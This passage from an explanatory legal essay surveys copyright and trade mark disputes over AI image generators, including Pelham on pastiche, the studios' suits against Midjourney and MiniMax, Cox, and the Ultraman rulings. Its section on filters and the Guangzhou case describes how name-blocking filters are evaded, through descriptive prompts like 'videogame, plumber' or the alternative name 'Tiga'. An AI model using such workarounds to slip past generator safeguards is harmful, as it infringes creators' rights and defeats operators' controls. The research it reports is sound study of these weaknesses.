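The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* met the same obstacle in 2023. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court dismissed their claims over pictures users generated because the complaint didn't allege that those pictures were substantially similar to the training images. PayAuthors reports that the companies EVOX is suing are making a similar defence, saying that their outputs copy only a photographic "look".

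Novelists can have an easier time than illustrators showing that an AI output copies protected expression. Naraghi's *Courts Decline to Short-Circuit AI Copyright Claims* describes a ruling that even an abridged AI output may take protected expression, such as a book's plot elements and character development. A summary can therefore copy much of what a novelist created without repeating her sentences. A new picture in an illustrator's style has no plot to copy, so unless it repeats one of her characters or compositions, it may not copy anything protected.

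### How closely generators imitate particular artists

*Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested how well Stable Diffusion could imitate 70 professional digital artists. The researchers used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, to predict which artist each generated picture was meant to imitate. The predictions were right 81% of the time on average, compared with about 1.4% for random guessing.

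Mazda Moayeri and colleagues got a much lower figure in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024). Only about 20% of the artists they studied seemed at risk of having their styles copied through simple prompts. They argued that style is a set of features that often occur together across an artist's work, so a test should compare groups of pictures instead of single ones. They used works by 372 artists from WikiArt, an online art archive, to work out what distinguished each artist, then looked for the same features in pictures from three popular generators.

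The two results are compatible, because recognising whom a picture is meant to imitate is easier than reproducing what makes that artist's work distinctive. If one artist in a group paints mostly dragons, a classifier can identify an imitation of their work from the dragon. Testing with CLIP may also make Stable Diffusion's imitations seem better than they are, because early versions of Stable Diffusion used part of CLIP to interpret prompts, so the two models share some associations between names and pictures.

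Both studies are also old by the standards of image generators, and later models may well do better. A test of simple prompts also doesn't show what a competitor could achieve by fine-tuning a model on one artist's 300 drawings. Even a perfect score would prove only that the generator had captured the artist's style, which a defendant could admit without admitting infringement.

### Ghibli pictures and the pastiche exception

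In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and many users posted family photographs and memes redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, on social media. OpenAI said it blocked requests for the styles of individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles. This distinction was awkward because people closely associate Ghibli's look with its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, a living artist.

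A family portrait with Ghibli-like faces, soft light and painted clouds may copy only the studio's style. If the user adds Totoro, a Ghibli character, the picture also copies protected expression. In the EU, the user might then rely on the pastiche exception in the 2001 copyright directive, which also covers caricature and parody.

Pastiche had no settled meaning in EU law until 2026, when the Court of Justice defined it in *Pelham*. The makers of the 1997 song "Nur mir" had copied about two seconds of rhythm from a 1977 Kraftwerk track and looped it. Germany introduced a pastiche exception on 7 June 2021, and a Hamburg court held that the song was lawful from that date. Kraftwerk appealed, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the exception covers.

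They answered on 14 April 2026. A blog post by Andres Guadamuz, a law scholar, TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche*, divides their definition into four requirements. The new work must:

1. evoke one or more existing works;
2. be noticeably different from them;
3. use some of their characteristic elements that copyright protects;
4. engage with them in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue.

"Dialogue" includes tributes, humour, criticism and "overt stylistic imitation", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026). A work can be a pastiche even if its maker didn't intend one, as long as somebody familiar with the earlier work would recognise it as one. Concealed imitation and plagiarism don't qualify. The European judges left the German court to decide whether "Nur mir" qualifies,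 and that court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The judgment doesn't make style protectable. IPKat notes that the judges did not rule specifically on imitating a style and observed that the exception applies only to protected elements. So someone who takes nothing protected doesn't need the exception, but it becomes useful when a picture borrows more than style, such as a character.

Guadamuz thinks the definition covers much of what image generators do. His examples include a llama in the style of Gustav Klimt and Superman as painted by Caspar David Friedrich. The Superman picture is a good example because it borrows a character that copyright still protects. The llama doesn't need the exception. Klimt died in 1918, so his copyrights have expired in Europe, and gold ornament would probably count as style anyway. Guadamuz doesn't think the definition covers a generic fantasy landscape,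 which isn't in dialogue with any particular work, or a memorised copy, which only reproduces a picture.

In *From Sampling to Generative AI*, Migliore (2026) thinks the Ghibli pictures could meet all four requirements when they include protected elements. The lack of an intent requirement helps users, who don't control the training data and may not know which work a picture evokes. But it also leaves courts with a test designed for human artists. It is hard to see how a user can be in creative dialogue with a drawing she has never heard of, even if an expert would recognise the borrowing.

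In *The pastiche exception in copyright law* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that a user who types "in the style of" an artist and publishes the first plausible result has done enough to create a dialogue. This is hard to reconcile with the European judges' decision to disregard the user's intention. If an expert can see the dialogue in the picture, it shouldn't matter how long the user spent on the prompt. The firm's concern about pictures meant to replace an artist's work is better founded, because those pictures are more likely to conceal the imitation.

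Replacement also matters under the three-step test, which limits all these exceptions. Migliore expects the test to become the main constraint on AI pastiche, particularly where cheap outputs replace commissioned art. Szpunar's answer about competition is weaker for pastiche, because a pastiche by definition uses protected parts of the artist's work.

The Wolters Kluwer blog post *All you need is dialogue* predicts that *Pelham* will change bargaining more than everyday practice, because music distributors will still want proof that artists have cleared their samples. Publishers and advertisers who buy pictures may be just as cautious.

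Britain has had its own pastiche exception since 2014. Anyone relying on it must also show "fair dealing", so a court considers whether the use took more than necessary or competed with the normal exploitation of the original. The operators of a dining show based on the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses* failed to show either pastiche or fair dealing. They had reproduced the characters and catchphrases instead of making something noticeably different, and the show competed with licensed stage versions. *Pelham* doesn't bind British courts, but they can take it into account. The court in Getty's case against Stability might have considered AI pastiche if Getty had not dropped its claim over outputs.

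### The case for a right in style

Existing law leaves style mostly free to imitate, so some artists want a new right against imitation by machines. The argument for this right is that machines imitate cheaply, the imitations displace the artist, and her own work made them possible.

A client who wanted an illustrator's style without her fee used to have to hire someone else who could draw like her. Now the client can get an imitation by typing a sentence. The Ghibli craze showed how fast a style can spread when imitating it costs almost nothing. But the low cost alone doesn't justify a new right. Photography also made portraits cheap, and the law did not give portrait painters a right to stop it.

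The argument depends more on the premise that imitations displace sales, which is stronger for some creators than for others. A Ghibli-style picture of someone's family hardly replaces a ticket to a Ghibli film, but the illustrator sells single pictures to clients, and an imitation can replace exactly that. Her case is also more specific than market dilution. A client who asks for her style by name has shown interest in her work specifically, so a lost commission would be easier to trace to the imitation. The studies of style imitation measured pictures rather than commissions, so they can't show how often this happens.

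The premise that her work made the imitation possible is plainly true when someone fine-tunes a model on her drawings. It is less certain for a general model, which may have learned a similar style from her teachers, her imitators or other artists who draw rain in brown ink. The premise is also true of human imitators, who have to study her work before they can draw like her. The difference is that an AI developer copied the drawings, and the law on training already governs those copies. If the copying was unlawful, she has a claim without a style right. If an exception allowed it, a style right would take back part of what the legislature had permitted.

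Opponents reply that art depends on borrowing. Emiliou wrote in his *Pelham* opinion that artists have borrowed from past creations "since the dawn of time". Verfassungsblog's *The Antagonistic Unity of Copyright and Freedom of the Arts* (2025) reports his view that the EU's copyright directive is already too strict on artists who reuse protected works. A style right would restrict them further. Its supporters could limit it to machine imitation, but many artists now use generators in their own work. A court would then have to decide how much of an imitation an artist must draw by hand for it to be allowed.

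Style also lacks a clear boundary. Registers and dates can help establish who made a drawing first, but they are little help in establishing who first combined thin ink with rainy streets. The method used by Moayeri and colleagues defines an artist's style by comparison with a reference collection, so adding a few similar artists to the collection could make the same style look less distinctive. If style could be owned, the illustrator might find that hers belonged to an older artist she had admired as a student.

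If the law gave artists a right over their style, large companies would probably hold many of the most valuable claims. A studio owns thousands of pictures in a consistent style, often made by employees, and can pay lawyers to defend it. An animator who left after twenty years might find that her former employer owned the style she draws in. Legislators could reduce this risk by giving the right only to individuals and forbidding them to transfer it. But publishers and studios could still demand a broad licence as a condition of work, and freelancers would often have little power to refuse.

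These objections are weakest when someone fine-tunes a model on one living artist's work and sells the results to her clients, because the source of the style is clear and the sales directly replace hers. But the artist already has her best claim under existing law in that case, since the seller copied her drawings to train the model. A new right would add most where that copying was lawful or happened in a country where she can't easily sue. Elsewhere, it would mostly extend her control to imitations whose link to her work is harder to prove.

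Companies can also restrict imitation without a new law. Euronews' *Copyright win* (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT would no longer help users write like Hemingway. Such a policy protects artists only as long as the company keeps it, and it doesn't affect generators that people run on their own computers.

### The user who asked for the illustrator's style

The first user's picture is probably lawful in the United States if it imitates the illustrator's style but shows a new scene. To show infringement, she would have to find one of her 300 drawings whose protected parts reappear in the picture. *Steinberg* would help her if the user's street had the same buildings, viewpoint and arrangement as one of hers. Using brown ink and showing rain, as she does, would not be enough, even if all her friends mistook the picture for her work.

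The result is likely to be the same in Britain and most of the EU, although the illustrator could rely on Rosati's view there. The result is less certain if the generator adds the fox with the torn ear, since the user may then have copied a protected character. An EU user who posts the picture online as an open tribute could plausibly call it a pastiche. That would be harder to argue for a user who sells it to the illustrator's regular client as an ordinary commission, because the sale conceals the imitation and replaces her own work. Naming her in the prompt doesn't turn her style into protected expression, though it may help her show that any likeness wasn't a coincidence.

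## Outputs that copy protected works, and who answers for them

A near copy of an illustrator's drawing is easy to test for infringement, unlike a picture that takes only the illustrator's style, because a judge can compare it with the original. Film and comic-book characters are less straightforward. The main lawsuits over generated images centre on them, because users ask for them by name and the studios that own them can afford to sue. Once a claimant has shown copying, the court must still decide who is liable: the user who typed the prompt, the company that ran the generator, or the developer that trained the model.

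### When a character is protected

American copyright can protect a character separately from the film or book it appears in. California's federal courts use a test from *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about a man who built and sold replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car. The Ninth Circuit held that a character must:

1. have physical as well as conceptual qualities;
2. be distinct enough for people to recognise it as the same character wherever it appears;
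3. be especially distinctive and contain some unique elements of expression.

The Batmobile passed because it was always a bat-like car full of crime-fighting gadgets, although its shape had changed over the decades. The Moodsters, five creatures that each stood for an emotion and had a matching colour, failed in 2020 in their creator's lawsuit against Disney over the film *Inside Out*. The same court regarded colour-coded emotions as an idea, and noted that the creatures had looked quite different from one version to the next.

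Because copyright protects the character and not just particular frames, an output can infringe even if it matches no picture in the training data. Suppose a user asks for an image of Yoda, the small green Jedi from *Star Wars*, buying vegetables. No film contains that scene, and the model may have learned Yoda's ears and robe from thousands of film stills, toy photographs and fan drawings. The result still copies Yoda, but Carlini and colleagues' search for near-identical copies of training images would miss it.

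The illustrator's fox probably qualifies if it keeps its torn ear and raincoat from drawing to drawing. If she had drawn it only once, she would still own the copyright in that drawing but would find it harder to stop someone from putting a similar fox in a new scene.

### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, also a defendant in the artists' class action, in Los Angeles federal court in June 2025. Warner Bros. sued it separately in September. Judge John Kronstadt approved consolidating the two cases that November, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*.

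Much of Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) consists of Midjourney outputs pictured beside the studios' characters. Its character descriptions closely follow the *Towle* test. Minions, for instance, are yellow and capsule-shaped, with one or two brown eyes, metal goggles and no visible nose.

Most of the prompts name a character, and many ask for a film image, as in "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". Those outputs prove that Midjourney can draw the characters, but they say little about what happens to a user who wants something else. Two other examples are more useful for that. "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man, and the single word "Pixar" produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.*

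The studios repeatedly allege that Midjourney's service stores data about their works and that Midjourney "accessed the data". This wrongly suggests that a diffusion model works like a search engine for pictures. But the studios don't need this theory to win their claims about outputs. If Midjourney trained on pictures of Yoda and the output looks like Yoda, how the model represents him doesn't much matter.

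Midjourney charged subscribers between $10 and $120 a month and reportedly made $300 million in 2024. The studios say that before they sued, they asked Midjourney to block their characters, as it already blocked nudity and violence, and that it ignored them.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), Midjourney said in its August 2025 answer that its model makes pictures from scratch by applying patterns it has learned, as any artist would. It also said it couldn't actively police tens of millions of users and relied on copyright owners to notify it. Midjourney pleads fair use too, a defence that can succeed for one picture and fail for another. A picture that jokes about Darth Vader might be fair use even if a poster of him isn't. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the studios may therefore have to prove many infringements separately.

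#### What each side must hand over

In 2026 the parties fought mostly over evidence. Midjourney asked for documents about the studios' use of generative AI and for every prompt the studios' lawyers had tried while preparing the complaints. Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin ruled on both requests on 15 June.

The blog post *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) reports Midjourney's argument that if the studios were building similar models, they were conceding that the technology is transformative. Richlin rejected this because the purpose factor of fair use concerns what the defendant did with the works. But he ordered the studios to produce documents about generative AI that they had developed, trained or approved for making consumer images and videos of the characters in the suit, since these could be relevant to market harm and industry custom. The studios did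 not have to produce documents about tools for internal use.

Richlin refused Midjourney's request for the unused prompts because they were part of the lawyers' preparation for the lawsuit, which American law protects from disclosure. Midjourney had said that without them the studios could pass off their own engineered images as typical. Richlin replied that the lawyers' tests were "infinitesimal" compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts connected with the studios' works. The two sides were already working out how to take a statistical sample of those subscriber prompts.

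The ruling hides the lawyers' failed attempts to make the generator infringe, and the blog's author worries that this makes it harder to find out how much effort an infringing output takes. But a fair sample of subscriber prompts would be better evidence than the lawyers' attempts, because it would show what paying users ask for and get.

Midjourney asked for a review on 29 June. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the studios' training on other people's works would be "powerful evidence" that the industry considers such training fair use. The parties finished briefing the request in July, according to *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026).

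The studios got more in return, namely access to Midjourney's training data. On 29 September Richlin approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to copy all the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) adds that the transfer includes captions and that a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The lawyers will be able to count the pictures of Shrek that Midjourney used and read their captions.

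### Who makes the picture

Direct infringement means doing the infringing act oneself, for example by making a copy or displaying it in public. It doesn't require intent to infringe, so ignorance isn't a defence, though it may reduce the damages. A user who asks for Darth Vader and prints the result on T-shirts could clearly be liable, and so could one who asks for a "superhero fight scene" and doesn't recognise Spider-Man in the result.

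The studios would rather hold Midjourney directly liable than pursue its subscribers. But American courts generally look for "volitional conduct", meaning that the defendant itself must have caused the copying and not merely owned the machine. The 2008 decision about the 1.2-second television buffer is also a leading authority on this point. A cable company let customers record programmes on its own computers, and the court held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy. Midjourney can similarly argue that its subscribers make the copies, because they request the images.

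The entertainment lawyer Robert Rosenberg told Bloomberg Law, "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work." The Supreme Court's 2014 Aereo decision gives this view some support. The majority held that Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, itself performed the programmes even though subscribers chose what to watch, mainly because it resembled a cable company. The reasoning in Justice Scalia's dissent may help the studios more. He contrasted a copy shop, where customers decide what to copy, with a video-on-demand service, which chooses the films it offers.

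An image generator fits neither comparison perfectly. A copy shop's customer brings the original, while Midjourney's customer brings only words and the program supplies Yoda's appearance. But nobody at Midjourney selected that particular picture of Yoda for the customer. The prompt should make a difference. A user who names Yoda has at least chosen the character, but if a user types "superhero fight scene" and gets Spider-Man, it is hard to treat that user as the only person who made the copy.

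Another lawyer, Randall McCarthy, objected that an output may be only a step towards a finished work, and that nobody infringes "before you're done painting". This seems wrong as a general rule, because the reproduction right covers drafts, though the user's later changes could matter to fair use. The objection also doesn't address Midjourney's "Explore" page, where the company displays subscribers' pictures to attract new subscribers. Displaying a picture there is easier to attribute to Midjourney than generating it, though the studios would still have to show that their characters appeared on the page.

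Midjourney also says the studios could have sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Act can shield a company from damages for material it stores at a user's direction, if the company removes infringing items promptly once it learns of them. The lawyers Bloomberg Law interviewed disagreed about whether this protection covers an image generator. The protection fits storing a finished picture much better than producing one. Removing one picture of Elsa from the Explore page also does not stop the next subscriber from generating another.

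### What *Cox* changed

A company that doesn't infringe directly may still be liable for its users' infringement. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces the two forms of this liability, contributory and vicarious, to a 1971 decision. Under the old rule for contributory infringement, a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and caused, encouraged or materially contributed to it. Vicarious liability applies, even without knowledge, to someone who has the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it. CALI's casebook chapter *Indirect Infringement* describes a department store that was vicariously liable for counterfeit goods a trader sold on its premises, although the store knew nothing about them.

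Both forms of secondary liability require someone to have infringed directly. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a judge dismissed music publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic in March 2025 because the possibility that unidentified users might prompt Claude for lyrics didn't establish direct infringement, but she let the publishers amend the claims.

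On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court made contributory infringement much harder to prove. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music files. Over two years Cox had cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the companies $1 billion.

All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, or offered a service "tailored" to infringement, meaning one without substantial lawful uses. Knowing about infringement and continuing to provide the service isn't enough.

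Ochoa criticises the majority for relying on cases about products. Sony, which won a 1984 case over its video recorder, had no contact with buyers after the sale, so it couldn't know which buyers would infringe. A service provider has a continuing relationship with its users and may learn who is infringing. The criticism applies even more strongly to an image generator, which handles every prompt. But this is an argument for changing the rule, which lower courts must apply as it stands.

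AI companies were quick to use the decision. *The New York Times* dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI in June (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). The newspaper then tried to add a claim that Microsoft had tailored its systems to OpenAI's infringement, but Judge Stein refused because it hadn't shown good cause for changing its complaint (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

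Midjourney filed a similar motion in July 2026, arguing that the studios hadn't alleged any affirmative encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that *Cox* still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement. Judge Kronstadt had not decided the motion by 17 October, the date of PayAuthors' report. A win for Midjourney would remove only the contributory claim, leaving the claim that Midjourney itself copies the characters.

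#### The ruling against MiniMax

The studios' other suit shows what encouragement can look like. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing the Chinese company that trades as MiniMax, which is behind the picture and video generator Hailuo AI, and Nanonoble, an affiliate in Singapore. MiniMax advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", with generated clips of the studios' superheroes. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, the studios also say MiniMax sponsored tutorials on how to make videos such as one of Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park.

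Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case on 22 May 2026, two months after *Cox*. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), he found dozens of the characters distinctive enough to protect under *Towle*. He also found that sample outputs made by the studios' lawyers plausibly showed that Hailuo readily produces infringing images, and that the advertising plausibly showed inducement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026) notes that his opinion reproduces one of the samples, which shows the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO.

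He also held that the American court had jurisdiction, because the companies had applied for an American trade mark on the name MiniMax. This matters to creators everywhere, since many foreign companies that run generators have American customers but no office in the United States.

Blumenfeld, like Judge Orrick in the artists' case, did not decide whether the allegations are true. MiniMax has since raised an unusual counterclaim. According to Williams's *AI Litigation Tracker*, it argues that Disney accepted Hailuo's terms of use when Disney's lawyers tried the service, and so must either compensate MiniMax or be in breach of contract. Disney denies that a contract existed. If the argument succeeded, a generator's owner could make testing for infringement very risky by adding a suitable clause to its terms.

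Midjourney's conduct looks less like encouragement than MiniMax's. The studios say Midjourney uses their characters to promote its service, and they can point to the Explore page, but a gallery of subscribers' pictures is a less direct invitation than a paid tutorial. Midjourney's motion therefore has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

#### Ignored notices, special-purpose tools and released models

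Two early rulings suggest that *Cox* may have limits. In one, described in Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026), a photographer had sent Twitter more than 100 takedown notices without result. Six days after the *Cox* decision, a Los Angeles judge let his claims proceed, reasoning in a footnote that Cox itself had at least tried to discourage infringement. An illustrator who sends notices to a generator's owner could cite this ruling. But the ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that failing to act isn't enough for liability, and an appeals court might not accept it.

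The other ruling concerns NVIDIA, which sells a toolkit for building language models. The toolkit has many lawful uses, but the authors suing NVIDIA focused on scripts inside it that, they say, served only to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. In May 2026 a judge accepted that such scripts could be tailored to infringement.

This reasoning helps with models that people download. The developer of a general image model can compare itself to Sony, which sold video recorders, because the model has many lawful uses and the developer can't see what people do with it. After *Cox*, a claim against the developer over users' outputs should usually fail unless the developer encouraged users to infringe. A small add-on file trained only to draw Elsa is more like NVIDIA's scripts. Its maker could still argue that some pictures of Elsa are parodies, but would have trouble arguing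 that parody is a substantial use of the file.

*Cox* didn't rule on vicarious liability, so copyright owners may rely on it more. Midjourney can supervise what its users make, since it runs the generator and already blocks other kinds of pictures. Its financial interest in infringement is harder to show. Earlier in the case, an appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online, and nothing showed that the chance to infringe had attracted them. Midjourney's subscribers also pay monthly fees. The sample of their prompts could help the studios if it shows that many subscribe largely to make pictures of famous characters.

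### The Ultraman rulings in China

Chinese courts have been more willing to tell AI services what precautions they must take. Two cases concern Ultraman, a Japanese television hero, and his Chinese licensee brought both.

In the first case, which the Guangzhou Internet Court decided in February 2024, a website generated pictures using another company's model. When the Ultraman licensee's staff asked for pictures of the character, the website produced them. The court held that the website had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation, even though it hadn't trained the model. It also found the website at fault for failing to warn users about infringement, give copyright owners a way to complain or label its pictures as AI-generated.

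The website had started to block the word "Ultraman" by then, but users could still generate the hero by asking for "Tiga", one version of him. The court ordered the website to filter well enough that ordinary prompts would no longer produce him. The court awarded only 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and refused to make the website delete training data it didn't hold.

In the Hangzhou case, users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to a platform, trained small add-on models on them and shared the models with others. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform had not infringed directly but had assisted its users' infringement, because it should have known what they were doing. An appeal court upheld the 30,000 yuan award in December 2024. The judges weighed how famous the character was, how obvious the infringement was, how the platform made money and what it could reasonably have done to prevent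 the infringement.

An American court applying *Cox* would probably have decided the Hangzhou case differently, because the platform had many lawful uses and negligence does not establish the intent that *Cox* requires. A copyright owner would have had to show that the platform promoted the Ultraman models, or argue that each model was a separate tool tailored to infringement. The Chinese approach gives services a clearer reason to build filters, although damages of a few thousand dollars are a weak incentive for a large company.

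### How well filters work

Disney and Universal suggest that a service could reject prompts that ask for protected characters or check each picture before the user sees it. Blocking names is easy, but it would miss a prompt such as "Superhero fight scene", which names no character.

In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), Luxi He, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested image and video generators on a set of popular characters. The generators often drew a character from a description that left out the name, and sometimes two general words were enough. "Videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario, as one would expect if most plumbers in the training captions about video games were Mario.

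The researchers also tested common safeguards. One has a language model rewrite the user's prompt to remove references to a character, as OpenAI did with its DALL·E generator. Another is a negative prompt, which lists what to leave out of the picture. Rewriting alone didn't work well enough because the rewritten prompt could still describe the character. Adding negative prompts considerably reduced the number of protected characters generated.

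In January 2024 the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported similar results in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. Midjourney gave them characters from *Toy Story* when they asked for "animated toys". They published striking examples but no rate, so their article doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get such images. Neither study tested the models that people use now.

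Checking the finished picture catches characters that the prompt doesn't mention, but the service needs reference pictures to compare it with. The service can easily keep pictures of Mario and Elsa, but it won't have the illustrator's fox unless she sends it in. A filter strict enough to catch every fox in a raincoat would also block many lawful pictures. Filters also can't determine whether a picture of Darth Vader is a parody or whether the user has a licence.

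In the United States, failing to install a filter doesn't by itself make a company liable for contributory infringement. In *Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court treated the lack of filters in a file-sharing program as evidence that its makers intended to encourage infringement, but only alongside other evidence, such as their courting of users of an earlier piracy service. Installing a decent filter still helps a company, because it makes it hard to argue that the company encouraged infringement.

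### How American damages are counted

A successful claimant can ask for her losses and the infringer's profits, or for statutory damages, which don't require proof of either. Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A judge can award as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing.

Statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, not the number of copies made. The owner of a generator that produces a million copies of one drawing normally faces one award for that drawing, as it would for ten copies. The jury in *Cox* reached $1 billion by awarding just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The trial judge later found that the jury had counted some songs twice, once for the composition and once for the recording.

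Having many users doesn't necessarily lead to multiple damages awards either. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed only one award over a copied floral fabric that had passed from a textile company to several clothing makers and shops, because the textile company shared liability with all of them.

This method limits the damages Midjourney could owe. If the studios proved wilful infringement of 200 works and won the maximum for each, they would get $30 million, a tenth of the company's reported revenue for 2024. An order to stop generating their characters could cost Midjourney more if those characters are a large part of what subscribers pay for.

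The rule is less helpful to people with few works, and many illustrators can't use it at all. An American court can award statutory damages only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing it.

### The near copy of the illustrator's drawing

Suppose the second user typed "fox in a raincoat, rainy street, ink", got a near copy of the drawing on the illustrator's dress, printed it on 500 tote bags and sold them. In the United States, the user has infringed directly by reproducing the drawing and selling the copies. Fair use is unlikely to help, because *Warhol* counts against a use that shares the original's purpose, and both the user and the illustrator sell the drawing as decoration.

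Her direct claim against the company that runs the generator depends on who makes an output, which is unsettled. The prompt helps her because the user asked for a fox and the generator produced her fox. If the user had uploaded her drawing and asked for a variation, the company would look much more like a copy shop.

After *Cox*, her contributory claim is weak unless the company advertised with her drawings. She should still report the output, because if the company ignores her and goes on producing the fox, the Twitter ruling gives her an argument she wouldn't otherwise have. Vicarious liability is less promising, because she would have to show that people pay for the service partly to get her foxes. Her claim against a developer that only released the weights is weaker still, and she would do better to argue that the weights themselves contain her drawing.

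If she registered the drawing in time, she can ask for one award of statutory damages, whether the user sold one bag or all 500. Otherwise she has to prove what she lost or what the user earned, and on 500 tote bags either amount may be less than a lawyer charges for a first letter.

A Chinese court might require more of the company, but the Hangzhou judges' factors favour famous characters. A service can hardly claim not to recognise Ultraman, but it could reasonably claim that it didn't recognise her fox until she complained.

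## Artists' names, watermarks and removed credits

Copyright protects an illustrator's drawings but not her name. A company can advertise that its generator imitates her, or the generator can put something like her signature on a picture she never drew, without copying any of her work. Creators who object have mostly turned to trade mark law, which forbids sellers from misleading buyers about who made or approved a product. In the United States they have also tried a 1998 rule against removing credits from copyrighted works.

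### Midjourney's list of names

The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* say that Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, posted a list of about 4,700 artists on the chat service Discord to show whose styles the generator could imitate. Several of the plaintiffs were on the list. They also complain about Midjourney's gallery of subscribers' pictures, which included some made with those artists' names in the prompts.

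The artists first relied on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their names. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* explains that they later replaced that claim with two under the Lanham Act, the federal trade mark statute. The first, false endorsement, requires an artist to show that a company used her name commercially in a way likely to make buyers think she sponsors or approves its product. The second concerns trade dress, the look by which buyers recognise who made a product.

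Judge Orrick let both claims proceed in August 2024. Midjourney had objected that the artists identified nothing false. Orrick replied that the claims depend on whether consumers were likely to be confused, and he left that question for summary judgment, when there would be evidence.

The artists may find it hard to prove that Midjourney's list of names suggested they endorsed the company. Many of the people on the list are dead, and few readers would suppose that thousands of artists had agreed to promote one company. Midjourney can also argue that it used the names only to describe what its program does, and American trade mark law generally allows a business to refer to someone by name if it doesn't suggest endorsement. An advertisement that named one living illustrator beside pictures in her style would be much more misleading.

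An illustrator wouldn't have to be famous with the general public to claim false endorsement, because courts ask how well the advertisement's audience knows the person. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit revived such a claim by a group of surfers after the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch printed an old photograph of them, with their names, in its catalogue. An illustrator known to children's publishers could therefore have a claim if a company used her name to sell them an image generator, but probably not if the company were selling to people who had never heard of her.

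The trade dress claim is more ambitious because it comes close to claiming a style. The artists say that each of them has a recognisable combination of visual elements, which users can call up by typing the artist's name because of CLIP, the model that matches text with pictures. Judge Orrick agreed with Midjourney that the artists have "no protection over 'simple, cartoony drawings' or 'gritty fantasy paintings'", but he wanted to consider all the elements together, along with the use of CLIP and the names.

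In 1992 a federal judge in New York stopped a company from selling prints that closely resembled Itzchak Tarkay's pictures of women in cafés, because the look of his pictures was distinctive enough to count as trade dress. Since 2000, however, the Supreme Court has required anyone claiming a product's design as trade dress to prove that buyers associate it with a single source. If an illustrator's buyers like her thin brown ink and rainy streets but don't take them as a sign that she made the picture, she has no trade dress. A trade dress claim is therefore much less useful to an artist early in her career than to one with a large following.

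The artists' false endorsement and trade dress claims don't depend on how Midjourney trained its model. Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025) summarises a June 2025 order that refused the artists access to Midjourney's training data from sources other than LAION. The court held that the data was irrelevant to whether Midjourney had falsely implied an endorsement, and that a trade dress comparison needs only the outputs. An illustrator who can't prove that a company copied her drawings could therefore still sue over the use of her name.

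If she won, a court could order the company to stop using her name and award her the resulting profits or compensation for her losses. She wouldn't need a registered copyright. But the Lanham Act doesn't provide statutory damages in ordinary cases like this one, so if she couldn't trace any money to the use of her name, she might get only the order to stop. Her best case would be against someone who trains an add-on file on her 300 drawings and sells it under her name to people who think she made it.

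### Which models produced Getty's watermark

Getty's trade mark claims concern a name that the generator put on pictures. Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, describes the grey translucent banner, bearing the name Getty Images or iStock, across every picture on the agency's websites. Customers must buy a licence to get a version without it. Stable Diffusion's training data included many pictures with the banner, and the model sometimes drew a distorted version of it on pictures it generated.

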